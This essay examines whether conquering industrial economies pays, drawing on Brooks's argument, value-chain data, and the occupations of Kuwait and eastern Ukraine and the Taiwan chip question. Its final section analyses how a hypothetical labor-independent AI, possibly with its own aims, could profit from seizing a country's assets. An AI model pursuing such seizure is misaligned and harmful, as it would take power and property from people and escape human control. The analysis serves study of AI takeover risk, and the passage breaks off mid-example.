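Companies also share the work of developing new technology. In 1992 three competitors, America's IBM, Germany's Siemens and Japan's Toshiba, agreed to share the cost of developing a new semiconductor chip. New alliances of this kind in information technology and biotechnology averaged 6.5 a year in 1970–75, 26.5 in 1976–79, 110.8 in 1980–83 and 271.3 in 1984–87, according to one study that Brooks cites. In another study, 71 percent of 839 alliances joined two companies in the same market. By many estimates, over 90 percent of all alliances were within Western Europe, the United States and Japan,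 and they were most common in fast-changing fields such as aerospace, electronics and defense.

Brooks argues that a conqueror could once capture a technology more or less whole, but might now get only part of it. A conqueror who seized Siemens in 1992 would not have controlled the IBM and Toshiba laboratories working on the same chip. The loss would depend on how the partners had organized the work. If each had a complete copy of the design, capturing one partner would be enough to obtain this chip, though not the next one. If each had developed a different part and kept the details to itself, the conqueror would get only Siemens's part. Brooks counts the agreements but does not distinguish between these arrangements.

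The foreign partners might also leave, for the same reasons customers would stop buying from a captured transmission plant. A company can usually choose among several research partners, and it has little reason to choose one whose work might stop without warning.

An alliance can also connect the conqueror's own companies to the country he attacks. Suppose his leading chipmaker develops its products with a laboratory in the target country. If his missiles destroy the laboratory, they also set back his own chip industry and his future weapons. This loss counts toward the full balance of the war rather than the yield of conquest, but a government deciding whether to attack would still have to consider it.

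The argument assumes that companies still belong to particular countries. If they had become "stateless," as some writers claimed in the early 1990s, it would make no sense to speak of the conqueror's own companies. Brooks replies that research at the time found a company's national origin still mattered a great deal. He has data on the spread of alliances and on companies' national origins, but his conclusion that conquest would break the alliances is an inference. He also argues that the same changes in production let rich states get much of what they want through foreign investment, but this affects their willingness to conquer, not the yield of conquest.

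### How far has anyone tested the argument?

Brooks describes his arguments as deductive, and his data cover their premises. His figures on investment, trade within companies, and alliances between companies are good evidence that production has changed. They don't measure what a conqueror gained from a country with this kind of economy, because no such country had been conquered. Brooks acknowledges that there are too few cases for a strong direct test.

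His closest case is Soviet rule in Eastern Europe, which became a heavier burden on Moscow as the region developed. He gives it little weight because the region lagged far behind the West and largely missed several of the changes he describes. Another reason for caution is that Moscow lost money mainly by selling oil cheaply and overpaying for machinery, not because production was dispersed or the economy was knowledge-based.

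Brooks included the argument in a wider study of multinational companies and war, *Producing Security* (2005). In a 2006 review, Brian Pollins praised the book as clear and comprehensive, but noted that much of its evidence came from cases and anecdotes and that some arguments were more convincing than others. Jonathan Kirshner was more critical in a 2007 review essay, *The Changing Calculus of Conflict?* According to a 2008 summary on the blog To Prove Nothing, he thought Brooks had oversold the argument. In his view, Brooks had identified ways globalized production could affect decisions about war, including by lowering the economic benefits of conquest, but had not established how strong these effects were.

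Kirshner's objection applies to the 1999 article too. Brooks gives good reasons to expect a lower yield but doesn't estimate how much lower, and his arguments are compatible with either a small drop or a large one. If conquest of an industrial country once yielded a third of its output a year, a drop to a quarter would hardly matter to a conqueror who expected an easy victory, but a drop to 3 percent would almost eliminate the economic motive.

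Brooks also points out that the most advanced countries no longer seem to want each other's territory, which he thinks is probably no accident. This is weak evidence for his argument, because powerful countries have also mostly stopped conquering poorer states whose wealth would be easy to extract. Extracting oil does not require risk capital for inventions or a partner in another country's semiconductor industry. *Crude Calculations* argues that existing theories cannot explain this restraint. Whatever else keeps rich states from seizing oil fields may also keep them from seizing each other's factories.

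*Productive Pacifists* (Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues, 2020) links a state's interest in territory to how much its own economy depends on *land rents*, the income from owning land and the resources in it. The paper finds that conquest has become less profitable overall, but that some states still have strong economic motives for it. A government that depends on oil and mineral revenue might want more territory even if it did not know how to run a captured software company.

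In the introduction to *Producing Security* (2005), Brooks concludes that the dispersion of production makes peace among the great powers more likely, but he sees no basis for optimism elsewhere and finds a net negative effect among developing countries. In a later book, *The Political Economy of Security*, he likewise finds that globalized manufacturing sometimes helps to keep the peace and sometimes endangers it.

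*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026) argues that trade in value chains deters war better than other trade does, because a country needs foreign inputs to make strategic goods and these inputs "cannot be appropriated after conquest." The study covers all international crises and whether they escalated, using qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions that regularly accompany an outcome. It finds that value chains make conflict less likely overall, and uses the semiconductor industry to illustrate why.

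This study is the best evidence so far that dispersed production restrains governments. It is indirect evidence about the yield because it measures whether crises escalated, not what occupiers extracted. A government might back down because it feared losing imported chips during the fighting, even if it expected the occupation to be profitable.

### Is production still so dispersed?

Brooks wrote when companies were rapidly spreading production across the world, a trend that has since slowed. *Recent Developments in Global Value Chains* (Baatar, Lumba and Mariasingham, 2025) distinguishes exports that cross only one border before they are used from exports in longer chains. The longer chains accounted for 48 percent of world trade at their peak in 2022 and 46.3 percent in 2024. Trade in these chains is also more volatile. In 2023, it fell by 5.35 percent, while single-border trade grew by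 0.18 percent.

Nearly half of world trade still crosses several borders, so Brooks's premise holds up well. But that is a share of exports, not of everything a country produces. A conqueror could still tax rent, local food and dental visits even if every export factory closed. The loss would be much larger for a small country that exports most of what it makes than for one with a large home market.

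Services now take part in these chains more than goods do. Baatar and colleagues date the change to 2019 and find especially steady growth in finance, telecommunications and other services that companies can deliver digitally. This probably makes conquest less rewarding, because foreign customers can leave a captured software or insurance company without waiting for anyone to build a new factory, and the company may own little that the conqueror could use.

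The chapter by Baatar and colleagues is part of the *Global Value Chain Development Report 2025*. According to the report's summary, *Key Messages and Findings*, the average chain has had more stages in many economies since 2020, partly because companies have rerouted trade around disruptions. The summary also reports that the share of value-chain trade held by the most involved economies fell from 76 percent in 2010 to 63.6 percent in 2025, so more countries now take a substantial part. Yet production and investment have also been concentrating in technologically advanced regional centers, and an apparently wider choice of suppliers often hides continued dependence on a few.

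The value of a captured plant depends on how many countries its supply chain crosses and how many companies could take over each stage. A chain can cross ten borders and still depend on a single supplier for one stage. Baatar and colleagues note that specialization has given a few countries much of the world's capacity for some products, and that highly specialized products with few suppliers create choke points. A conqueror who captured a choke point would have the power over prices that Brooks thought would be short-lived. He would also be more exposed to choke points elsewhere, because the sole supplier of an essential input could shut down his new plant.

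Electric vehicles show how concentrated a modern industry can become. China made 76.9 percent of the world's output in 2023, according to *Key Messages and Findings*. The United States, Germany and Japan had long shared the lead in gasoline cars. Electric vehicle batteries still need minerals from a few other countries, such as cobalt from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and lithium from Chile. China's lead is some evidence against the argument that supervision stifles innovation, because its government directs industry far more than most Western governments do. But China is only loosely comparable to an occupied country, because its carmakers compete fiercely with each other and can expect to keep much of what they earn.

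Recent trade patterns suggest that political barriers more often reroute value chains than cut them. Direct trade between rival blocs has suffered, but indirect trade has generally held up, and Chinese and American companies now do more business through countries such as Mexico and Vietnam. A conqueror under partial sanctions might therefore still get his inputs by paying middlemen more. In the transmission plant example, he would be closer to keeping 16 units a year than none.

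China, the United States and the European Union have reduced the share of foreign work in what they consume, which suggests that some production is returning home. Governments usually want this because it makes their countries less vulnerable to foreign pressure. *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* warns that the shift could unintentionally make war more likely. Suppose domestic companies supplied half of the inputs that the transmission plant now buys abroad. A 20 percent rise in foreign prices would cost a conqueror 7 units a year instead of 14, and he would also have captured the domestic suppliers.

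## What have more recent seizures yielded?

Seizures since 1990 only partly test these arguments. Iraq occupied Kuwait for almost seven months in 1990–91. Russia has held Crimea and part of the Donbas, Ukraine's eastern coal and steel region, since 2014, and took much more territory in 2022. Kuwait relied on oil and foreign investments, and occupied Ukraine on coal, steel and grain, so neither had the kind of economy Brooks was writing about. Taiwan has that kind of economy, but nobody has seized its chip factories.

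### Kuwait, 1990–1991

Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, wanted Kuwait to write off $14 billion in loans and to pump less oil, according to The National. Kuwait resisted. He invaded on August 2, 1990, and soon declared Kuwait part of Iraq.

Iraqi troops looted Kuwait thoroughly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Vows to Return $1 Billion to Kuwait*, Iraq later promised to return more than $1 billion in gold, banknotes and silver coins from the central bank, which a Kuwaiti official called "only a fraction" of what Iraq had taken. Kuwait's finance minister expected Iraq to have trouble using the gold bars because they carried Kuwaiti seals, the Los Angeles Times' *Iraqis Crack Safe in Kuwaiti Central Bank* reported. Kuwait Airways sought another $1.2 billion for stolen planes and equipment, according to MEED's *Long-running dispute intensifies with programme of asset seizures*.

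Although Iraq had annexed Kuwait, it behaved like Olson's roving bandit, and its looting of industrial equipment destroyed more value than it transferred. The Oil & Gas Journal's *U.N. Mission Report Confirms Kuwait's Industry Is in Tatters* (1991) summarizes the findings of a United Nations mission that inspected the oil industry in April 1991. At one fertilizer plant, two recovery units worth $4.1 million had been uprooted and reportedly shipped to Iraq. Their removal cut the plant's ammonia capacity by 86 percent.

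Iraq ran very little of the industry it had captured. Kuwait's national refining company shut its three refineries on the day of the invasion. The largest reopened in September to supply the Iraqi army and local drivers. Until January it processed about 75,000 barrels a day, a tenth of the three refineries' combined capacity. Most of the skilled staff had fled. By the time of the UN visit, the company that pumped crude oil had 28 percent of its normal workforce and the refining company had less than 10 percent.

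Kuwait held much of its wealth abroad, where an invading army could not reach it. In 1987 the country earned $6.3 billion from foreign investments and $5.4 billion from oil, according to the Library of Congress's Country Studies. By early 1990 the investments were worth over $100 billion. On the day of the invasion, Kuwait's finance minister signed a hasty letter giving managers abroad authority over the state's funds, according to a British government file, the FCO's *Hong Kong* (1990). The United States, Britain, Japan and others froze Kuwaiti assets to keep them from Iraq, and most central banks then let the exiled government use some of the money. That government promised about $5 billion for the military buildup against Iraq and for countries that the crisis had hurt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kuwaitis Are Not ‘Gung-Ho’ for War* (1990).

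Brooks uses the emptied accounts of Kuwait's banks to show how easily money can be moved out of a conqueror's reach. Kuwait's $100 billion in foreign investments is better evidence, because it was a much larger sum and helped pay for Iraq's defeat. But Iraq failed to get the investments partly because foreign governments refused to recognize the annexation. If they had accepted Saddam as Kuwait's legal ruler, he could have claimed the investments without moving them.

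Iraq could not sell Kuwait's oil either, because the UN imposed a trade embargo within days of the invasion. When Iraqi forces withdrew, they blew up 798 of Kuwait's 914 working wellheads and left 603 of them on fire, according to the UN Compensation Commission's *Executive Summary of the Report and Recommendations Made by the Panel* (1996). Iraq blamed allied bombing, but the panel found that Iraqi explosives had caused most of the fires. Crews needed eight months to put them out.

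Overall, conquering Kuwait was a disaster for Iraq. Iraq's economy shrank by 56 percent in 1991, under both bombing and sanctions, according to official figures cited by The National. Iraq also paid $52.4 billion in compensation, finishing only in January 2022, according to UN Geneva's *Iraq makes final reparation payment to Kuwait for 1990 invasion* (2022).

Kuwait's oil could still have earned billions of dollars a year for a conqueror with buyers and a few years to rebuild the workforce. The occupation is evidence that an embargo can cut off an oil state's main source of income, and that financial wealth held abroad is hard to capture. Because Kuwait had few factories, the occupation provides no evidence about whether seizing them pays.

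### Steel and coal in occupied Ukraine

The industries Russia captured in Ukraine are more like those Liberman studied. But the fighting there has never stopped, so one has to distinguish plants the war wrecked from plants Russia captured in working order but could not run at a profit.

The steelworks of Mariupol, on the Sea of Azov, belong to the first group. Together with a coke plant at Avdiivka, they had produced 10 million tons a year for the Ukrainian company Metinvest, according to S&P Global (2025). Russian troops destroyed the Azovstal works in the siege of 2022. Meduza's *Russian official says Moscow will not restore Azovstal Iron and Steel Works* (2023) quotes a Russian construction official as saying that restoring the plant would be "impossible and unprofitable."

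The city's other works, Ilyich, was badly damaged. Russian media announced in December 2023 that it had resumed some operations with 3,700 workers, but CEOBS's *Examples of environmental harm in Ukraine* found from satellite images that much of it was still derelict, and cites reports that people were selling its machinery for scrap. Russian forces did take some steel from the port. Metinvest, which had more than 234,000 tons in stock when the war began, asked buyers not to purchase the steel they took, according to Kallanish's *Russia cuts down Ilyich plant for scrap*.

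Steelworks farther east survived the fighting of 2014, and for almost three years several of them kept using iron ore from the Ukrainian side of the front line. When Ukraine cut off that trade in 2017, they had to stop production until Russian ore replaced it. This fits Brooks's account of a captured plant that loses its suppliers, but it also shows the limits of the argument, because a large neighbor with its own ore could supply the plants instead.

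One of these plants, at Alchevsk, made armored steel and artillery shell casings for the Russian army and supplied Russia's main tank manufacturer, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Fire engulfs Alchevsk metallurgical plant amid Russian air defense failure* (2026). Ukraine's security service announced that its drones had stopped production there, but the Kyiv Independent could not verify this in *Ukraine hits key Russian plant in occupied Luhansk* (2026). If it is true, an enemy attack stopped the plant after years of military output.

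The surviving plants also have ordinary commercial problems. In 2025 Valery Sherin, whose company manages the largest steel and coking plants in the occupied Donbas, told a meeting at the Russian parliament that the sector was losing money every month. The Moscow Times' *Metallurgical Plants in Occupied Ukraine Seek Russian State Aid Amid Industry Crisis* (2025) reports his explanation that flat steel prices had fallen 17 percent in a year and that moving metal by rail to the Black Sea port of Novorossiysk cost about $45 a ton, which wiped out any profit on exports. He also said one plant expected its electricity tariff to rise by 125 percent. Sherin was asking for subsidies, so he had reason to emphasize the sector's problems. Still, plant managers in occupied France in 1943, by contrast, had no trouble finding buyers.

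Coal has done even worse. Ukrainian officials estimate that Russia's proxies exported 2.8 million tons a year to Russia between 2014 and 2022, worth about $288 million a year, according to Meduza's *Russian companies abandon unprofitable mines in occupied eastern Ukraine* (2025). Moscow then invited private investors to revive the industry. Two Russian companies leased 15 mines and soon gave up nine.

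The larger company, Don Coal, had expected a profit within five years. By late 2025 it had handed back seven of its ten mines and was asking Moscow for a loan of 40 billion rubles, about $500 million, at 3 percent interest. The government suggested buying coal from Siberia instead, as The Moscow Times reported in *Coal Mines in Occupied Luhansk Face Risk of Closure* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Mass Layoffs, Unpaid Wages Hit Coal Mines in Occupied Luhansk* (2026) reports that the last three mines shut in March 2026, by which time the company had lost 25.7 billion rubles. Ukrainian military intelligence expects coal output in occupied Luhansk to fall by 65 percent in 2026, and mines are flooding because nobody is running the pumps (h.ua, *На окупованій Луганщині видобуток вугілля прогнозовано скоротиться на 65%*, 2026).

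The occupation authorities blame these closures on debt, a lack of credit and a shortage of skilled workers. They made that shortage worse in 2022 by conscripting miners to fight, much as Sauckel took workers from French factories for German ones. Resistance does not explain the closures, since the miners had gone without pay since December and were asking for their wages and jobs.

Occupation may not explain much either. More than half of Russia's own coal companies were losing money by the end of 2024, according to The Insider's *Mine over matter*. Razomua.media's *Rostov Company Leased Five Luhansk Mines—and Went Bankrupt Without Paying Wages* quotes a Ukrainian energy expert as saying that most Donbas coal was unprofitable even before 2014. We can learn little about conquest from a mine that loses money under any owner. The occupation probably did add an investor with a short time horizon.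 Ukrainian officials in Luhansk say that before two of the mines closed, people were cutting up equipment there and taking it to Russia.

### Grain, a nuclear plant and the budget

Farmland has been a better prize. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Rebuilding Occupied Ukraine for Extraction* cites Ukrainian reports that Russia exported more than two million tons of wheat from occupied Ukraine in 2025, using ships that disguise their ownership and cargo. Sanctions hamper this trade less than the steel trade because buyers cannot easily tell where wheat was grown.

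The Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, has yielded Russia almost no electricity. Its six reactors supplied about a fifth of Ukraine's electricity before Russian troops captured it in March 2022. The last reactor stopped generating that September, and for at least the next three years the plant drew power from outside to cool its fuel. The buildings were largely intact, but the plant was on the front line, its power lines were damaged, and the collapse of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 drained its reservoir. Its staff fell from around 12,000 to about 4,500 by early 2024, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Russia still benefited from holding the plant, because Ukraine lost the electricity.

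Russia spends far more on the occupied regions than it visibly takes from them. The table gives gross sums for different years, so the comparison is rough.

| Flow | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Coal exported to Russia, 2014–2022 | about $0.3 billion |
| Wheat exported in 2025, at an assumed $230 a ton | about $0.5 billion |
| Planned federal transfers to four annexed regions, 2023 | about $5.3 billion |
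| Development money for the occupied territories, average for 2024–2026 | about $3.9 billion |

Moscow's transfers to the four regions for 2023 came to 483 billion rubles and made up over 90 percent of their budgets, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Federal secrets* (2023). The regions were therefore raising less than 54 billion rubles themselves. In the years just before the invasion, transfers made up around 20 percent of Russian regions' budgets on average, according to OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw.

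Dependence on federal subsidies has since fallen. The head of the occupation government in Donetsk says they made up 83 percent of its budget in 2023 and 67 percent in 2025 (Романова, in *Російські дотації досі покривають дві третини бюджету окупованої Донеччини*). But income tax is now the main source of regional revenue in Russia, and many taxpayers in Donetsk are soldiers, officials and builders whom Moscow pays, so part of the new "local" revenue is probably federal money coming back. Russia's deputy prime minister Marat Khusnullin does not expect the occupied regions to reach an average Russian balance until 2036, according to Most.

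These transfers overstate the loss from occupation because they leave out private companies' profits and include spending on the war. Firms linked to the son of Ukraine's ousted president Viktor Yanukovych earned "billions of rubles" from coal, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Son of ousted Ukrainian president allegedly involved in sale of coal* (2025). Novaya Gazeta Europe calculates in *Front money* (2024) that occupied Luhansk, Donetsk and Kherson spend about a third of their budgets on defense. Removing a third of the 2023 transfers would still leave $3.5 billion, more than four times the value of the coal and wheat together. Some of the rest goes to rebuilding after the fighting, which is also a cost of the war. The preliminary estimate in Murdoch's *Russia’s war has devastated Donetsk Oblast, with losses already exceeding $26 billion* (2026) covers only one region.

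The occupied regions have also lost many of the people who made them productive. Mariupol had about 430,000 inhabitants before the siege, and its exiled city government thought that around 100,000 remained when it ended. The siege damaged or destroyed 90 percent of the city's buildings, according to a UN figure cited in *Russians snap up new homes built on Ukraine 'graveyard'* (Sokolova, 2026). Moscow is trying to replace the lost residents with Russians, and Eurasia Daily Monitor cites reports that more than 60,000 already live there. In occupied France, by contrast, most of the workforce stayed, and Germany could begin placing orders within weeks.

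Occupied Ukraine is therefore strong evidence that a long war fought across an industrial region can destroy most of what a conqueror might have taken. It is much weaker evidence against Liberman, who never claimed that ruined industry would be profitable. It doesn't test Brooks's argument well either, because Russia took part of a middle-income country with old industries. Russia also has aims other than revenue. Crimea gives it a naval base and control of the Sea of Azov, and it might accept a financial loss for both.

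### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies design. In the early 2020s, Taiwan produced about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips, nearly all of them in TSMC's plants. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force.

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that "nobody can control TSMC by force." He said an invasion would leave the factories inoperable because they depend on a constant connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts, engineering software and fault diagnosis.

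Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the most critical machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could disable these machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. Even if ASML didn't disable them, the machines would soon stop working without its parts because they need frequent maintenance.

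This is like the transmission plant under an embargo, but worse for the conqueror because the suppliers are harder to replace. The plant's owner could replace his in two years, whereas China has spent far longer trying to develop its own equivalent of ASML's machines, with enormous state support.

Both companies had reasons to make the plants sound useless to an invader. TSMC wants to discourage an attack, and ASML wants governments to let it keep exporting. The claim is also much stronger for the newest production lines than for older ones. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, was making fairly advanced 7-nanometer chips by 2023 without any of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. Its engineers could probably restart some of Taiwan's older lines, particularly if a few local engineers stayed, and could take the newer machines apart to study them. China would then earn something from the plants,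 though far less than TSMC does.

Some Chinese commentators have still argued for taking the plants. In 2022 Chen Wenling, chief economist at a Chinese government-linked research center, said China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. She wanted to secure China's own supply, which Liu said a seizure could not do. A better argument for seizure is that China might gain even if the plants never ran again, because its rivals depend on them more than it does.

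Suppose the conqueror gets 10 units of advanced chips a year from the island and 20 from elsewhere, while its main rival gets 80 from the island and 20 from elsewhere. If the plants close, the conqueror's supply falls from 30 to 20 and the rival's from 100 to 20. The conquest yields nothing and the conqueror loses a third of its supply, but it gains power relative to its rival, which used to have more than three times as many chips and now has the same number.

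Ukraine has suffered a smaller loss of this kind. As Russian troops approached Pokrovsk in 2024, the owner of the mining complex there began evacuating workers. The complex had supplied about 90 percent of the coking coal that Ukraine mined for its steel industry (OSW 2024), so the advance hurt Ukrainian steelmaking before Russia had extracted any coal there. The Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development has since cut its estimate of Ukraine's steelmaking capacity by 80 percent, to 8 million tons a year, partly because of lost territory (S&P Global 2026). The 80 percent figure exaggerates the damage, because much of the old capacity was already idle and the country made only about 21 million tons in 2021.

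The advantage from denying a rival Taiwan's chips might last years rather than decades, because chips already in use would keep working and the rival would build new plants. TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024. This gain also belongs in the full balance, not the yield. Denial is a better argument for attacking Taiwan than for conquering it, because missiles or a blockade could close the plants at much lower cost than an occupation.

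It does weaken a well-known proposal for protecting Taiwan. *Broken Nest* (2021), by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, suggested that Taiwan should threaten to destroy its own chip plants if China invaded, since China needs the chips too. In the invented example, carrying out that threat would bring the conqueror level with its rival. The threat deters only a government that cares more about its own supply than about the gap between it and its rival.

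### Raw materials and complex factories as prizes

Workforce figures do not fully support the idea that conquerors should take oil, ore and grain rather than complex factories because raw materials need so few workers. Kuwait's oil-producing company normally had about 5,000 employees, so the country's oil income in 1987 was roughly $1 million for each of them. TSMC's revenue in 2022 was also about $1 million per employee. Adjusted for inflation, Kuwait's figure is higher, but less than three times TSMC's.

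Kuwait's oil industry and TSMC differ in how easily a conqueror could replace their workers and supplies. Kuwait lost most of its oil workers and nearly all its wells, yet 27 firefighting teams from ten countries had put out the fires by November 1991, and the industry later recovered. Many companies can drill a well, but if TSMC's engineers fled, a conqueror would have to find people who knew its particular production lines. Even if the conqueror automated their work, it would still lack ASML's parts.

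Donbas coal was unprofitable despite being a raw material. The mines are deep and old, they flood when the pumps stop, and they employ many people to produce coal that sold at low prices in 2025. Wheat from the same occupied territories continued to sell. Metal mining is still mostly at the planning stage, although one company received licenses in January 2026 to explore for and mine copper, zinc, gold and silver in Luhansk. The resources most worth seizing cost far less to produce than they sell for, can be produced without specialized supplies from abroad, and are easy to sell under sanctions. Kuwaiti oil met the first condition better than almost anything else in the world, but Iraq could not export it under the embargo.

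## Which obstacles vanish for an AI that needs no human labor?

Germany needed French mechanics between 1940 and 1944, and France needed miners in the Ruhr in 1923. Much of the dispute over whether conquest pays is about how hard such people will work for an occupier, if at all. A *labor-independent AI* is a hypothetical AI that could operate, repair and supply captured assets without human workers. It would remove some obstacles to profiting from conquest, but those unrelated to workers would remain.

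"Supply" here means robots could dig the ore and drive the trucks. The AI would still have no mines or factories outside the captured territory. How much of a captured economy it could use depends partly on whether it acts for a human government or has its own aims.

| Obstacle | For a labor-independent AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes and slow work | Vanishes | Production continues without workers |
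| Hidden effort by skilled workers | Vanishes | The AI does the skilled work |
| Harm from censorship and close supervision | Vanishes | Output no longer depends on inventive local people |
| Flight of skilled workers | Shrinks | They still take knowledge of particular machines with them |
| Control costs | Shrink | The AI need not make people work, but must guard its assets |
| Missing inputs and foreign suppliers | Stays, and may grow | Robots and computers need parts too |
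| War damage and sabotage | Stays | Broken machines produce nothing, whoever owns them |
| Equipment that its maker can lock | Stays | The lock does not depend on local workers |
| Loss of credit and investors | Vanishes only outside human markets | An AI that buys from people still needs their trust |
| Loss of innovation | Depends on the AI's own research | Robots alone do not produce new designs |

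### Without the workers

A strike hurts an occupier by stopping production. If robots had dug the Ruhr's coal in 1923, the miners' strike would not have reduced output, and Berlin's payments to strikers would only have fed their families. The quagmire view would lose most of its force. So would Liberman's reply, since hunger and repression raise output only where production needs people.

Brooks expected a conqueror to have trouble telling whether an engineer was thinking or idling, and to stifle innovation by watching too closely. An AI that did the engineering itself would still have to check that its robots and software were working properly, but it would not need bonuses or threats. Van Evera predicted that censorship would make local scientists less productive, but that would not matter to an AI that did not need their work.

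Plunder might become more attractive, since an AI that could reassemble and run advanced machines anywhere would lose less by shipping them home.

The flight of skilled workers is harder to dismiss, because their knowledge leaves with them. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that every employee in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI testing organization METR, replies that companies will already have trained AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could also work it out by trial and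 error.

Her first reply is weaker for captured plants than for an AI's own. In peacetime, companies can train an AI on factories they can enter, and those are least likely to include a rival country's. Trial and error also takes time and ruins equipment. AI Impacts, a research group, makes a similar point about power grids and chip manufacturing, where much of the knowledge is local, engineers pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organizations have found it difficult to copy. An AI could not be confident that it could replace these engineers until it had tested this.

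Controlling the population would cost less. An occupier pays partly to make people work and partly to protect its troops and property, and only the first expense would disappear. The second might grow, because people the occupier has no reason to employ have less to lose by cutting a power line than workers who depend on the occupier for wages and rations.

### Keeping the machines running

A steelworks needs ore, coal and electricity even if robots run it. *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, revised in May 2026, uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. It assumes that robots and AI replace every worker but production methods stay the same. Output could then double in about a year if the economy reinvested everything and concentrated on heavy industry. Growth is limited by how fast machines and factories can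 produce more machines and factories. According to figures in the sequel, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, making labor free, instead of paying for robots and computers, would shorten the doubling time only from about 15 months to 14.

These calculations concern an economy growing in peacetime with access to everything it needs. A conqueror might not have that access, and equipment wears out. In the American data behind Part 1, equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year. At 15 percent, a captured plant that could get no replacements would lose almost half the value of its equipment in four years, about as long as Germany held France. This overstates physical wear, because some machines lose value only by going out of date.

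Replacing workers with machines also creates new needs. A French mechanic in 1942 needed food, most of which came from French farms. A robot needs motors, batteries and sensors, and in the Part 1 model the software that controls it runs in a data center, where chips make up about half of the capital. An embargo on chips would therefore shrink a labor-independent AI's workforce as well as idle the factories that use chips. The workforce would shrink slowly, since existing chips keep working for years, but a conqueror that relied on robots would depend on more foreign suppliers than Germany did.

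The robots also need a working connection to the data center, and both need power. A bomb or a saboteur could therefore stop a plant by cutting the connection or the power, without damaging the plant itself. With no people working inside, the AI would face fewer saboteurs there, but it would have to protect the cables, substations and pipelines that run through a hostile country.

Locked equipment could become a bigger problem as factories automate. A conqueror needs fewer local workers to run a plant that relies more on software, but the software's maker can switch off more of that plant from abroad. ASML's reported ability to disable its chipmaking machines is an early example. A very capable AI might write its own control software, but it would still need any parts that only the original manufacturer can make.

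### Money and new ideas

Angell warned that confiscation would destroy credit and that the collapse would spread to the conqueror's own economy. This obstacle would vanish for an AI that neither borrowed from people nor traded with them. But such an AI would also have no use for the bank deposits, shares and bonds it could seize.

The AI could ignore credit only if it could do without human suppliers. If it needed a machine part from the Netherlands, it would have to offer something in return, and the seller would have to believe payment was coming.

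Brooks also expected investors to avoid a conquered country because they feared confiscation. An AI that financed everything from its own output would not need these investors, but it would still have to compare repairing captured plants with other uses of its resources. Suppose that repairing a plant takes 10 units of resources and the plant then yields 3 a year. A government that can borrow at 5 percent should repair it. At the maximum growth rate in the Part 1 model, an AI that put the 10 units into its own industry would have about 17.5 a year later, so the repair would be a poor investment. No real economy is likely to grow that fast, but an AI with good opportunities at home would abandon many captured plants that a human government would restore.

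To innovate without human scientists, the AI must be able to do research itself. Otherwise, all the difficulties of financing and supervising scientists would return. According to Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, AI agents in 2026 were very close to being able to continue AI research without people, though far more slowly. AI research takes place mostly on computers, but developing an alloy or a drug also requires making and testing it, so progress there depends on laboratories and robots as well.

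If the AI could do research, it could do so at home, so a captured technology company would be worth only its equipment, data and existing designs. Some of those designs would be incomplete because foreign partners held the rest.

### The prize shrinks too

An AI that needs no human labor would not need a country's people, but their skills account for most of a rich country's wealth. According to the World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2024*, human capital made up 60 percent of the world's wealth in 2020. The full report, *Revisiting the Measurement of Comprehensive Wealth*, defines human capital as the present value of what today's workers can expect to earn over the rest of their working lives. The estimate assumes, for example, that a man who is 30 now will earn at 50 what 50-year-old men with the same education earn today.

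The 2021 edition of the World Bank's wealth report put human capital at 64 percent of wealth in 2018, both worldwide and in high-income members of the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD). In those OECD countries, it came to about $396,000 of the $621,000 in total wealth per person. The other $225,000 was in buildings, machines, land, natural resources and foreign assets. An AI that had a use for half of that $225,000 would want about 18 percent of the country's wealth. In high-income countries outside the OECD, several of them oil exporters, human capital was only 34 percent of wealth, so an AI with no use for the population would give up less.

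These figures exaggerate the AI's disadvantage compared with a human conqueror, because people consume much of what they earn. If workers earn 60 units and an occupier has to leave them 45 to live on, he gains at most 15 from their labor. The AI therefore gives up 15 units rather than 60, plus any output lost because it can't run some machines as well as the workers did.

Many buildings and machines exist only to serve human customers. Part 2 puts US fixed assets at roughly $50 trillion, most of it in housing, commercial real estate, retail and healthcare. In the model, a planner can demolish any of these assets and reuse the parts to build heavy industry faster. Even if the planner recovered an unrealistically large share of their value, energy output would double at most a few months sooner.

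Part 2 gives two reasons for this. Most of the assets are used to supply people, whose consumption cannot fall in the model, and houses are of little use for building factories. A conqueror that did not care about living standards could ignore the first reason, so it might gain somewhat more than the model suggests, but the second would still apply.

An AI short of electricity would save more time by capturing power stations than machine factories. In the model, American output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country now produces little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy output takes about four years to double at normal working hours, because power stations need so much capital.

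Even useful factories would suit an AI imperfectly. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* points out that companies chose their production methods for a world where labor is expensive and people have to be present. A car plant has walkways, lighting and controls that fit human hands. Humanoid robots could use them, but an AI designing its own plant could leave most of them out. Owners have also bought durable equipment that pays for itself over decades, while an AI that expected rapid growth might prefer cheaper equipment that it could build sooner.

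How much of an economy the AI could use depends partly on whom it serves. An AI working for a government with millions of citizens could use captured farms, clothing factories and perhaps apartment blocks, while one whose only goal was more computers and power stations would leave most of these alone.

### An invented comparison

Suppose a captured economy could produce 100 units a year but produces only 80 under a human occupier. The occupier spends 45 on supporting the workers and 5 on control, which leaves 30.

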